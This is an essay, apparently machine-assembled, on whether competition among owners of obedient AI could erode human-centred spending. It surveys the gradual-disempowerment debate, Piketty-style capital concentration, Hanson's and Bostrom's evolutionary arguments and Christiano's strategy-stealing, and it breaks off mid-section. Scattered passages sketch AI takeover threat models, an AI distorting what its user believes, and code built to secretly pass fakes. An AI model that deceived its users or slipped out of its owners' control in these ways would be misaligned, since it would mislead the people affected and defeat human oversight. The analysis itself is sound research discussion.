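# Selection among owners when every AI faithfully obeys

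## What is selection among the owners of obedient AI?

Selection among owners is a possible effect of advanced artificial intelligence on who holds wealth and power, and on what they use it for. It could occur even if every AI system did what its owner wanted and owners could check that it did, whereas much of the writing on the dangers of AI concerns machines that pursue their own aims. Owners would still have different goals, and pursuing some of those goals would slow the growth of their wealth and power more than pursuing others. Competition might therefore change what the world's resources are used for.

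Suppose two owners have equal wealth and equally capable, equally obedient AIs. The first owner tells the AI to reinvest everything it earns. The second tells hers to spend part of the earnings each year on a school, an orchestra and the care of an elderly parent, and to reinvest the rest. Nobody cheats, and both AIs follow their orders and invest equally well. The first fortune grows faster, by the fraction of wealth that the second owner spends each year, so the second owner's share of their combined wealth shrinks even while she grows richer.

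An owner here is the person, firm, trust or state whose instructions an AI carries out, which researchers usually call the "principal". A human-centred owner uses some resources for human ends such as welfare, leisure, culture or care. A growth maximizer tells the AI to expand wealth or power as fast as possible and reinvests nearly everything. Most real owners would fall between the two.

Selection is a change in how common a trait is that happens because its bearers grow, survive or attract imitators at different rates. For it to happen, owners must differ in the trait, those differences must last for some time, and the trait must affect how fast owners grow. A family that saves for one generation and squanders in the next has no lasting trait to select. If one owner loves opera and another loves football, but both spend the same amount on their pleasures, the difference doesn't affect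 their growth. How common a trait is depends here on the wealth and power of its bearers rather than their number, so a way of using money can come to dominate the economy while the number of people who favour it stays the same or even falls.

The assumption of obedience is called intent alignment, which means that the AI tries to do what its owner wants. It requires much less than moral goodness. The AI researchers Jan Kulveit and Tom Davidson argued over the term in the comments on Davidson's essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Kulveit proposed that it describe an AI that does what its developer wants and approves, and that settles conflicts between those wants in a way that is not egregiously bad. He contrasted this with an AI that does what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. That kind of AI might decline to help its owner outgrow everyone else, whereas an intent-aligned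 AI helps. Obedience is an assumption, not a description of current systems, and one of Kulveit's co-authors maintained in the same discussion that those systems are not aligned.

### The claim that those who resist lose

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out in full the worry that competition could squeeze out human purposes even if no machine seeks power. It gives two reasons why economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well so far. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without people. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the economy, and labour has received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it has some reason to keep them healthy, educated and content. States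 that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would remove this dependence by doing the work better and more cheaply. Firms that insisted on close human oversight would lose ground to firms that handed decisions to machines, and states that relied on human soldiers and officials would weaken relative to states that did not. Eventually, decision-makers who yielded to this competitive pressure would displace those who resisted it. They argue that making each AI faithful to its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this, because society can drift away from human interests even while every system does its own job as specified.

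This claim about selection combines two ways a firm can resist competitive pressure. A firm that keeps human managers because it distrusts machines makes slower and worse decisions. A firm that automates everything and then gives a tenth of its profits to hospitals loses only that tenth. Obedient AI removes much of the reason to keep human managers, since the owner can get what she wants without them, but it doesn't reduce the cost of giving to hospitals. If AI is obedient, the remaining pressure is therefore mostly on spending.

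*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, raises the possibility that teams of humans and AI whose output departs from human values might outcompete people working alone because they are more efficient. This counts as selection among owners of obedient AI if the user asked for the departure, but not if the AI caused it by distorting what the user believes, since that AI would not be obedient. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI, sometimes without stating it. If progress stopped while people still did some necessary work, part of the old dependence on their work would survive.

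### Davidson's objection

Davidson accepts that human wages might vanish but argues that humans would keep their economic power because they own the capital. If machines draw no wages, all income comes from capital and goes to its human owners. If machines do draw wages, their numbers can grow as fast as people can build computers, which would push those wages down towards the cost of running the machines. If that failed, a state could tax the machines. Owners also don't need to understand future markets, because they can have an AI invest for them, much as venture capitalists invest for their clients today.

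Davidson adds that competition rewards owners for letting AI make the decisions, but offers no obvious reward for letting it keep the money. A person could let his machines earn as much as they can, without oversight, and still collect the proceeds. Davidson does expect economic power to concentrate heavily among a small part of humanity. But he doubts that everyone would lose power, because the heads of the leading states and companies are few enough to bargain with one another and would have truthful AI to warn them. In notes he labels very rough, he guesses that the disempowerment of all humans with alignment solved is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

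Kulveit's replies concern the gap between legal ownership and actual control. He argues that it is hard to hold a share of the whole economy during radical technological change, because new wealth appears in places where existing investors have no stake. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites an essay by Beren Millidge on the precedent of England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Property rights look solid in Britain or America only because a state enforces them. Once people live on dividends or public payments instead of wages, they depend more on that state's goodwill.

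Davidson asked why the state's protection of property would matter more than it does now, since all property already depends on the state. Another participant answered that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. That seems right, and it applies more to small owners than to large ones, who may have the means to defend what they own.

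Kulveit's most vivid example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, which descends from bodies that collected customs for the king from about the thirteenth century. The king then had a large say in the duties and could spend the money. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in what they collect or how it is spent. By analogy, human owners could end up as the nominal beneficiaries of an economy that runs without them. But another commenter objected that English kings were forced to give up their power. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way with those examples in mind. So a title can outlive the power behind it, but in this case it took force, or the fear of force, to separate them. If every AI is obedient, that force has to come from other people, meaning other owners.

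The owner of an obedient AI can be a firm or a state as well as a person. Kulveit expects a large institution's AI to serve the institution, not the person nominally in charge. If a government's AI serves the state, officials will end up rubber-stamping its decisions; if it serves the president personally, the republic will become a dictatorship. Davidson asks why officials would not foresee this and change the AI's goals. Perhaps they would, but an AI that follows an institution's instructions exactly may still produce a result that no one inside the institution wants.

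One of Kulveit's co-authors describes how this selection could happen without any AI disobeying. Some people might accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and then leave everything to their AI, to use as it pleases. Those who took the bargain would gain a short-run advantage, and others would have to match it to stay "solvent", even if they cared about the distant future. Nobody in the exchange tried to estimate how many people would take such a deal or how large the advantage would be.

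A narrower version of Davidson's central point survives these replies. Human ownership can outlast human labour, at least for people who can enforce their claims or whose state enforces them. Who those people would be remains an open question.

### Which humans would hold the capital?

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, so without strong redistribution, wealth tends to concentrate from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, an interviewer who writes on AI, say they think Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future. Their argument depends on what happens when an owner saves.

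When a rich owner saves more, the economy acquires more machines. As long as each machine needs a worker, the additional machines are less useful than those already in place, so the return on capital falls for every owner. Wages rise because each worker has more equipment to use. The saver may increase her own income, but she lowers the income of other capital owners by more than she gains. If all the rich save more, the share of national income that goes to capital shrinks. Accumulation by itself has therefore tended to limit the inequality it causes.

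The strength of the check depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap workers for machines when their relative prices change. Suppose capital per worker rises by 10 per cent. With an elasticity of one half, the return on capital must fall by about 20 per cent relative to wages before firms will employ the additional machines, so capital income falls by about 10 per cent relative to labour income. With an elasticity of two, the return needs to fall by only about 5 per cent, so capital income rises by about 5 per cent relative to labour income. The dividing line is an elasticity of one, below which economists call capital and labour complements and above which they call them substitutes.

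Most of the evidence suggests that capital has not substituted for labour easily enough in the past for its share of income to rise as it accumulated. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been highly substitutable for labour, at least in the United States. Capital's share of income in rich countries has moved between about 20 and 40 per cent, with no lasting tendency to rise as capital accumulated. In a reply excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read*, Piketty rejects the basic model behind this sort of objection and adds that things would be almost as bad even if the model were true.

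Trammell and Patel define full automation as a state in which capital is abundant and machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work, even for high pay, but nothing that consumers value would require them to. Because adding robots would no longer require adding workers, robots would stay useful as they multiplied, and the share of income going to their owners would approach 100%.

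They measure how unequal this could become with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If after full automation everybody saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks, the coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

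People save at different rates, which turns an argument about inequality into one about selection. If some owners persistently save more than others, their incomes pull further and further ahead. This holds whether they save out of greed or family pride, because a trust requires it, or because they can't think of anything else to do with the money. Before full automation, a family that ran through its fortune could send its children out to work, and an entrepreneur with little capital could overtake an heir. With full automation, wages no longer offer a way back, and the entrepreneurs are AI systems, which are themselves capital. Trammell and Patel conclude that a family that splurges could hardly ever recover.

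In their account the largest inheritance goes to owners with four characteristics:

- they start out richest;
- they are the most patient, or save as if they were;
- they invest most nearly in line with the Kelly rule, a formula for taking enough risk to grow fast without going bust;
- they are the most willing and able to commit themselves, and their heirs, to behaving this way.

Starting wealth is an advantage of position, while patience, appetite for risk and commitment are traits that selection can act on. These traits are compatible with almost any ultimate purpose. A charitable foundation that spends very slowly has them just as a miser does, and Trammell and Patel expect slow-spending foundations to gain ground. Their argument implies that selection disfavors owners who spend soon. Some of those owners care about human ends, but an owner can care about human ends and still spend slowly.

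### Will capital replace labour?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) disputes that easier substitution is enough for capital to receive all income. He agrees that AI may push the elasticity of substitution above one and that capital's share of income would then rise. But he argues that the share would approach 100 per cent only under one of two much stronger conditions. Either machines are perfect substitutes for people, so that no task remains in which humans have even a comparative advantage, or capital keeps accumulating without limit while wages lag.

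Capital can accumulate without limit only if its return always exceeds what savers require, and Albrecht thinks that AI raises the required return as well as the actual one, because fast progress makes last year's hardware obsolete. If equipment loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers want 3 per cent for waiting, a machine must yield more than 33 per cent a year to be worth building, however many machines already exist. If the yield falls below that, accumulation stops. Capital might by then take 60 or 70 per cent of income, which would be a transformation, but labour would still earn a share.

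We cannot yet settle the matter with data. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), Patel's interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, the participants call it surprising that labour still receives over 60 per cent of income after all the automation since the industrial revolution. They also observe that in a sense nothing has yet been completely automated, since every product's supply chain still includes people. Estimates from such a world are good evidence that labour has been a bottleneck, but weak evidence about what happens when it stops being one.

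Albrecht's argument matters less for selection among owners than it does for workers, because he treats inequality as the division of income between labour and capital and does not address how capital is divided among its owners. If capital took 70 per cent of income and labour the rest, thrifty owners could still grow richer relative to free-spending ones. Decent wages would weaken this process, since people could save from them and build new fortunes, but would not necessarily stop it.

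Another criticism is that Trammell and Patel assume the things most in doubt. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that their conclusion follows from their premises, but he lists several premises they leave unstated, including that humans remain the main holders of capital and that private property survives at any scale, up to the ownership of galaxies. By default, he would expect control to pass to AIs, or possibly to a small group of people. Kulveit makes a similar criticism in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* and gives the essay's central assumptions something like a 1% chance of holding. He points out that a property right is often a row in a database, and that it holds because a state is able and willing to enforce it.

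Assuming obedience resolves part of this, because machines that do what their owners want will not seize the capital for themselves, though owners might choose to give it to them. The point about enforcement still holds, because an owner who maximizes growth and has an obedient army has less need to respect a neighbour's recorded property claims. A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* who defends the survival of property rights presents it as one scenario among many.

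### Three outcomes that look alike

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "disempowerment" for situations that differ in who gives the orders and what the orders are for.

In one outcome, all humans lose influence. AIs, or institutions that no person steers, direct the economy and the state, and even presidents and billionaires have no control. Kulveit and colleagues mainly have this outcome in mind. They accept that people might stay comfortable for a time as the economy grows and has less and less to do with them, but they fear that people might eventually be unable to afford land, energy or food. Obedient AI makes this outcome the hardest to reach, because somebody's instructions still count unless the owners are institutions that no person steers or have signed their power away.

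In another case, a few humans gain the influence that the rest lose. Davidson thinks this more likely, and it is the natural reading of Trammell and Patel. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* describes the political mechanism, in which AI that replaces labour weakens society's incentives to care about people and makes existing powers more effective and entrenched. Life for the majority could still be pleasant. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, distinguish between receiving income from capital and controlling it, and note that nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour earns little, above all the elderly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentrated influence alone does not establish permanent disempowerment. One also has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why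 the available means of correction fail.

The remaining possibility is that human owners, perhaps a great many of them, stay in charge but human ends receive little. Every AI obeys and every owner's title is legally valid, but most of the wealth belongs to owners who told their AI to keep building, and most of what the economy produces is more capacity to produce. This differs from concentration of ownership, because a single owner of everything would have no rival to outgrow and could spend as lavishly as he liked, while a million owners competing to maximize growth might spend almost nothing on schools or orchestras. It also differs from a general loss of human influence, because any of the million could change her instruction tomorrow. How much she would lose by doing so depends on how quickly an owner who spends falls behind, and on whether the others can use their lead against her.

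## Why might competition wear away human values?

The worry that competition could squeeze out what people value is older than the current debate on AI, and at first it concerned living populations rather than fortunes. The economist Robin Hanson put it forward in a 2009 essay, *This is the Dream Time*, which treats the present age of plenty as a short exception in a long history of scarcity. His argument has three premises:

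1. People in rich countries live so far above subsistence that they can hold false beliefs and pursue costly ideals and still live long, happy lives.
2. Growth must slow, because a finite universe limits both discovery and resources, and incomes will then fall back towards subsistence.
3. Competition will continue, because descendants spread over vast distances will find it much harder to coordinate than we do.

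If all three hold, behaviour that doesn't aid survival or growth will fade. People near subsistence have no resources to spare for it, and those who avoid it leave more descendants.

Hanson expects those descendants to have more in common with ancient foragers than with us. Foragers also lived near subsistence in a fragmented world that changed slowly, and although they misunderstood a great deal, their habits mostly suited their surroundings. Our own habits often don't, at least judged by reproduction, since people in rich nations have fewer children than people in poor ones. Hanson cites the Hutterites, a Protestant sect that rejects birth control, as an exception. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, puts their average at nine children per woman.

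Slower growth alone would not bring back poverty. As Bostrom points out, average income rises when the economy grows faster than the population, and it has done so partly because people want fewer children than they could support and partly because human children take so long to mature. If some minds were software, they could copy themselves, and their numbers might double in days, which no economy could match. The second premise therefore depends on somebody multiplying without limit.

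In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Center for the Governance of AI, observes that many practices survive today although they seem to put their followers at a disadvantage. For example, some countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which are generally more dangerous. One explanation is that technology changes before selection can eliminate such practices. If technology stabilized, the practices best suited to it would have time to spread.

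Fifteen years later, Hanson thought he had narrowly missed the point. He had noticed that the modern world has fewer distinct cultures and weaker selection among them, but not that each culture now changes faster from within. He also had not considered how painful it might be to restore selection pressure. In The Trajectory's interview *Robin Hanson*, he warns that humanity is losing its capacity to adapt and that a more adaptive successor will probably replace the present order. This revision brings the danger closer, because if most cultures drift, a few groups that steadily keep habits favouring growth can gain on all the others long before the universe runs short of resources.

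### Would our descendants want only to multiply?

In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson extends the argument from behaviour to motives. The phrase "have many descendants" sums up what evolution favoured, but evolution gave humans a tangle of habits and desires that they barely understand. A creature that held this aim explicitly could work out which actions served it in a varied world. Hanson therefore predicts that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will know that they simply value having more descendants.

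He applies the prediction to artificial descendants as well as biological ones, and to communities that reproduce as units. A world government that rationed reproduction would not prevent the predicted outcome, because those best at winning the government's favour would multiply. He sees no escape except stopping evolution altogether, which would take a strong government over the whole civilization, and he thinks the risk of slow decay under such a government is too great. He allows that maximizing reproduction might also serve other values in some circumstances, but doubts those circumstances would last.

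Over a very long time, evolution has mostly produced creatures that want food and sex rather than descendants as such. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, suggest this is because nobody has enough children to learn which way of life produces more. Suppose one way of life yields two children with probability 2/3 and otherwise one, while another yields two with probability 1/3 and otherwise one. A person who tries each once, settles on whichever produced more children, and tosses a coin after a tie will choose the worse way of life a third of the time. Someone born with a taste for the better one never makes that mistake. Inherited tastes reflect the experience of many ancestors, which no individual could gather alone.

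An owner of capital has far more feedback to learn from. The owner can check a fund's value every day, and an AI can compare thousands of investments before it commits to one. So the obstacle that kept explicit maximizers rare in nature hardly applies to wealth, and an owner with an obedient AI can create a wealth maximizer with a single instruction.

Hanson later softened his prediction. In *More On Evolved Values* he compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to make a good impression rather than to make decisions. People declare values partly to show who their allies are, and different alliances need different values to unite them. Evolved creatures might therefore profess ideals much like ours while some other part of the mind pursued long-run influence. Professed ideals would help a school or an orchestra only so much, because it needs money as well as praise. But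 Hanson adds that people can stray less from their professed values when others can watch what they do, so allies who could inspect an owner's instructions to her AI might hold her to spending some money on the values she professes.

### Losing ground without dying out

Bostrom describes two ways in which competition could produce a rich and sophisticated world that is worth little. In the first, people who exist as software hire specialist programs to calculate, then talk, and finally decide for them. Those who insist on doing these things themselves lose to more efficient rivals, and eventually there is great wealth but nobody conscious to enjoy it. In the second, the workers stay conscious, but selection leaves them only drab, repetitive labour. Bostrom presents these outcomes as possibilities, not predictions, to weaken the assumption that evolution, left alone, will keep producing good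 results.

Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic" for agents who remain conscious and still do some things for their own sake. They could lose by running out of resources and dying out, or their numbers could hold steady while their share of the world's wealth kept shrinking. He regards even the milder outcome as a disaster, because others would take resources that could have served better purposes.

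Play and art might not survive competition even if they help people impress one another. A peacock's tail is useless except as proof that the bird can survive despite it, and much human extravagance may work the same way. Bostrom notes that lenders already prefer bank statements to expensive watches, and that future agents might let an auditor inspect them instead. Costly displays also need not be worth having. For example, at the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of wealth.

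Bostrom gives three reasons why it might not be enough for people who value such a life to pay for it with their own money. More productive rivals might rob them, either openly or by buying favourable laws. Over the generations, more people might give up eudaemonic aims than take them up. And if millions of people want such lives to exist in the far future, each may leave it to the others to pay.

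Bostrom's remedy is to change what competition rewards, for example by taxing practices that threaten eudaemonic agents and subsidizing those agents. A single country that tried this would fall behind countries that didn't. It might foresee this and abandon the policy in advance, so selection could affect behaviour before anyone had lost. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could control the process. This could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a stable alliance. He also concedes that a war over resources would not necessarily wipe out the eudaemonic side, because the two types would not divide neatly into opposing camps, and some eudaemonic agents might join the winning alliance on terms that protected them permanently.

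### What a model of selection favours

These arguments describe what competition might favour but do not derive it. *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart, 1990) adds natural selection to a model of economic growth in which population size depends on people's choices. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that maximise biological fitness given the available resources, and the population is as large as the environment can sustain.

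The people who prevail in Hansson and Stuart's model follow the golden rule of saving, which gives the highest level of consumption that every generation can enjoy. Let k be capital per person, f(k) output per person, and n the population growth rate. Ignoring wear and tear, each generation must set aside nk per person to equip the newcomers, which leaves f(k) − nk to consume. Consumption is highest when one more unit of capital yields exactly n. Saving beyond that point leaves every generation with less to consume. The survivors act as if they gave the well-being of their distant descendants the same weight as their own.

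Jason Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, notes that this ties people's discount rate to long-run population growth. Hansson and Stuart used European population figures since 1500 to estimate the rate at between zero and a few per cent a year. But Collins also notes that people in rich Western countries save well below the golden rule, which fits poorly with the theory that selection has already shaped preferences. *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (2011) examines one possible explanation, risk that affects everyone at once.

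For owners of AI, the model's important assumption is that success means having surviving descendants, who have to eat. Consumption therefore helps produce what selection rewards. If success instead means wealth and machines do the work, feeding people adds nothing to growth, and there is no longer a point beyond which extra saving is self-defeating. An owner who saves more than the golden rule prescribes then gains on one who follows it. The model therefore supports the claim that selection favours concern for the future, but its more comforting result, that the winners also consume as much as they can sustain, depends on conditions that full automation would remove.

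Selection also favours more concern for the future when traits pass more faithfully to the next generation. In *Evolved Preferences*, Hanson (1997) reports that sexual reproduction in a stable population should lead people to discount the future by a factor of two per generation, because a child carries only half of each parent's genes. He expects the longer horizon of asexual reproduction to win as we find other ways to exchange information. Instructions can also be copied in full.

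### A future that almost no one would have chosen

Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Under this definition, such a future isn't necessarily bad. The definition also doesn't cover all competition, since people deliberately have firms compete for customers and politicians compete for votes.

Assadi's historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers could get more food from the same area than hunter-gatherers, so they could support larger populations, and they tended to win when the two fought over land. Over thousands of years the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were worse nourished and more diseased than the foragers they replaced. The writer Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it wasn't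 a mistake, because nobody had chosen it for humanity. The example shows that a way of life can spread while making its followers worse off. But farmers won partly by having more people, whereas the owner of a robot factory can grow stronger without employing or feeding anyone.

Assadi identifies three conditions that could each, in principle, prevent an evolutionary future:

- A world government could forbid practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants to see spread.
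- Strong coordination could achieve the same without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited their licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved one spot along each day, and they policed the system themselves.
- A strong defensive advantage could let a group ignore its rivals. Some foragers on remote islands kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

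Suppose an evolutionary future is certain if there is no world government, no strong coordination and no strong defence. Its probability is then at least the product of three probabilities: that there is no world government, that there is no strong coordination given no world government, and that there is no strong defence given neither. A person who put these at 70, 60 and 50 per cent would get a minimum of 21 per cent. Assadi gives no estimate of his own. He wants to show that anyone who dismisses the possibility must be very confident about at least one of the conditions.

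None of the three looks certain. In *The Future of Darwinism*, Brian Tomasik (2013) describes both recurrent competition and a frequent trend towards cooperation, from multicellular bodies to human societies, and leaves open which will shape the future. The remedies also carry risks. A world government, for example, might become a tyranny with no outside rival to expose or replace it. Assadi observes that if competition shapes history as strongly as the argument supposes, our efforts to prevent the outcome may have little effect.

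*Liberalism Forever* (2026) is more hopeful about existing institutions. It credits property rights and freedom of contract with industrial growth, and democratic government with the welfare state, and expects these institutions to stay powerful through the AI transition. Their record is impressive, but it comes from a period when firms and states needed people, and full automation would make firms and states need them less.

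### Does selection favour selfishness or patience?

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disagrees with the common view that competition favours ruthless values. In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), he argues that anyone who cares about the future has reason to survive, gather resources and defend them, whatever they want the resources for. Suppose he wants to fill the universe with happy people and a rival wants to fill it with copies of himself. Christiano would first expand too, or join with others to stop the rival, and use his share of the resources to make people happy later. Selection would then not favour the rival's values over his.

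History doesn't look like this, and Christiano gives two reasons. First, animals, including humans, rarely work backwards from distant goals, so the ones that multiply are mostly those with an immediate urge to do things that lead to multiplying. Similarly, an organization that values expansion for its own sake expands more easily than one that must keep persuading itself that expansion serves some other purpose. Second, people can't copy their values into their successors. Children form their own ideas, and a charitable foundation drifts towards the values of the people available to hire. If machines could plan for distant goals and keep their values intact, both distortions would disappear.

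On this account, selection favours patience, so the people with the most influence in a thousand years will be those who care today about what happens then. Christiano expects their long-term wishes to be fairly altruistic, because people tend to think about the distant future in moral terms and seldom want to spend much of civilization's wealth on themselves. He guesses that a future built on humanity's long-term interests would be perhaps ten times worse than one built on his own values, but probably not a thousand times worse.

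The argument defends altruism better than it defends human ends in general. Christiano himself expects people's preferences about their own near future to lose nearly all influence. Wishes for a good dinner, a month of leisure or care for an ageing parent are mostly of this kind. A patient altruist may keep her share of the world's wealth, but she does so by giving up or postponing these things.

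A commenter on the essay asked whether agents with stable values could survive against less principled but more efficient designs. Christiano answered that a competitor unable to reason about the future looks weak in the long run, unless it first wins an irreversible victory, such as by killing everyone else. He put the chance that humanity would get through the transition with its long-term values intact at between 50 and 90 per cent.

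In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, Neil Crawford (2024) tests the argument with the replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory. If x is a group's share of the population and f is the rate at which it spreads, then dx/dt = x(f − F), where F is the average rate for everyone. A group gains share whenever it spreads faster than average. In Crawford's example, altruists who care about the long term start at 1 per cent of the population, and everyone else is indifferent to the future. If the altruists spread 50 per cent faster per year, they make up about 60 per cent after ten years.

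But other people care about the future too. Crawford adds fanatics, such as Nazis or religious extremists, at 0.2 per cent of the population and lets them spread 20 per cent faster than the altruists. The altruists rise to just over a fifth of the population and then decline, while the fanatics keep growing. Crawford admits that no group is likely to keep such an advantage permanently. The rates are invented, so the exercise can't predict who will win. It does show that selection for patience doesn't determine which patient people prevail, and growth maximizers may be the most patient.

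Crawford also doubts that people who care about the future will act boldly to shape it. They worry about doing irreversible harm and about whether they hold the right values, so they may hesitate while a ruthless group seizes power or a politician with short-term aims makes decisions that last for decades. The possibility of a group seizing power is a serious objection, because a single success could end the competition. The politician is a weaker counterexample, because Christiano's claim is about whose wishes continue to guide the future, not who changes it by accident.

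### What obedient AI changes

In the evolutionary stories, those who compete also do the work themselves. The forager has to hunt and the software mind has to calculate, so competition reshapes the minds whose values are at stake. An owner with an obedient AI competes through machines, which can be as single-minded as efficiency requires while she keeps her own mind, her friends and her garden. She no longer loses ground because her own mind is less efficient, though she may still lose ground because of what she spends.

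Owners also become less likely to return to subsistence. Incomes fall to that level when more and more people have to live on the same resources. If machines multiply instead, the pressure lowers what the machines can earn, and their owners keep the surplus. Owners would become poor if they divided their fortunes among more and more heirs, gave their AIs property, or had to spend everything on defence. Otherwise, an owner who spends freely can stay comfortable while her share shrinks, so hardship doesn't force her to change.

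Obedience also strengthens the argument that traits would persist. Assadi notes that AI systems need not age, that error correction could preserve complex values indefinitely, and that people could reset a system whose goals had drifted. Those abilities might let humanity choose its future and keep to that choice, but they would equally preserve a trust set up to hoard money. The more faithfully AI systems preserve each owner's instructions, the longer selection can act on the differences between them.

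Owners still compete when every AI obeys, though obedient AI might help rivals strike a bargain. Assadi mentions "treaty bots", which rivals would build together to enforce their agreements. But Assadi also mentions a 2015 programming contest that shows how hard it is to trust a jointly built machine. Contestants had to write nuclear warhead inspection code that looked innocent but would secretly pass fakes, and the winning program accepted an object with very little fissile material in it.

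Assuming that every AI faithfully obeys its owner strengthens Christiano's reply the most. Obedient AI would supply the long-range planning and stable aims that he thought history had lacked, and if every owner's AI is equally capable, the commenter's worry about inefficient altruists disappears. But a human-centred owner can keep pace with a growth maximizer only by putting off the things she wants the money for.

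## Can owners with human ends copy growth maximizers?

An owner who wants to endow schools and an owner who only wants a larger fortune at first need many of the same things, such as land, power stations, computers and protection from theft. If obedient AI can get these equally well for both, the human-centred owner can do whatever the growth maximizer does and differ only in how she uses the proceeds. Christiano examined this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The phrase comes from game theory, where a player "steals" a strategy by reasoning that any plan open to an opponent in the same position is open to her too.

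### The symmetry argument

Christiano builds on a proof in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In Taylor's game, each player chooses an action, and the players then divide a fixed total, set at one. The game is symmetric, so if two players swapped actions, they would also swap payoffs. The payoffs may depend on a fact about the world that nobody knows, and the proof holds whatever that fact is.

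Suppose one of 100 players has found a clever strategy. The other 99 can adopt it too, each acting independently. By symmetry, all 100 then expect the same payoff. The payoffs add up to one, so each player expects a hundredth and the 99 together expect 99 per cent, however clever the strategy is. More generally, for any whole number k above one, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the total on average, provided it knows how the others choose their actions.

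This is less reassuring for a narrow majority, and a minority has no guarantee of any share. A commenter on Taylor's proof pointed out that in some games, a coalition of almost two thirds of the players can't secure more than half of the total.

In Christiano's version, humans control 99 per cent of the world's resources and an AI that doesn't share their aims controls 1 per cent. If the humans divide into 99 groups, each as good as the AI at gaining influence, they should end up with 99 per cent of the influence. This requires the strategy-stealing assumption: for any strategy the AI could use to shape the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has a comparable one that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later how to use it, which matters because they don't yet know what they will want. Christiano considers the assumption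 close enough to the truth to reason from, though not strictly true, and lists eleven ways it could fail.

### When the rival is another human

Christiano was writing about machines with aims of their own, but his symmetry argument doesn't depend on what the rival wants, so it also applies when the rival is a human growth maximizer. Obedience also rules out the failure that worried Christiano most, in which people can build clever AIs but not obedient ones, so building a clever AI advances only the AI's own aims.

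Two practical obstacles also shrink. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* compares humanity to a hedge fund with a million dollars that accidentally hands $100,000 to a competitor. The fund could split the remaining $900,000 into nine equal funds and have each copy the competitor, but it might not be able to find out what the competitor is doing, or might lack the engineers to do the same. Taylor raises the related difficulty that the best way to gain resources depends on where one starts, so the owner of a harbour can't usefully imitate the owner of a mine.

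Christiano argues that an owner's AI can take the procedure a rival's AI used to find its strategy and apply it to her own circumstances, so she doesn't have to observe the rival and imitate each move. Dai, whose objections are discussed below, suggested "strategy matching" as a better name for this. An owner can match a rival this way without understanding the strategy herself, but only if her AI is at least as capable as the rival's.

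The 99 per cent figure from Christiano's example does not carry over, because nearly all resources there start on the human side, whereas growth maximizers might own a large part of the economy from the beginning. Some strategies work better for the larger side. For example, if growth maximizers trade only with one another, a human-centred majority can do the same and lose little, but a human-centred minority that did so would shut itself out of most of the market.

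A human rival also needs food and air, can change his mind, and makes mistakes. Several of the disadvantages that Christiano feared in a contest with machines are therefore smaller in a contest between people, unless the growth maximizer is a trust or a firm whose instructions don't depend on any living person.

### Investing and spending as separate decisions

Raymond Douglas, a coauthor of Kulveit's, lists strategy-stealing among the most prominent objections to their account of disempowerment and compares it to investing in index funds. Someone who owns a slice of the whole market earns the market's return, whatever she plans to do with the money. Douglas wanted somebody to work out what further assumptions the objection needs, and some of them come from finance.

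The economist Irving Fisher studied how a firm should divide its resources between today and tomorrow. HET Website's *Irving Fisher's Theory of Investment* sets out his argument with two periods. Let f(I) be what the firm produces next year if it invests I today, and let r be the interest rate. Its profit is f(I) − (1 + r)I. As long as each additional pound of investment produces less than the one before, profit is highest where f′(I) = 1 + r, so the last pound invested produces just enough to repay a pound borrowed at interest rate r. This condition doesn't depend on the owner's tastes.

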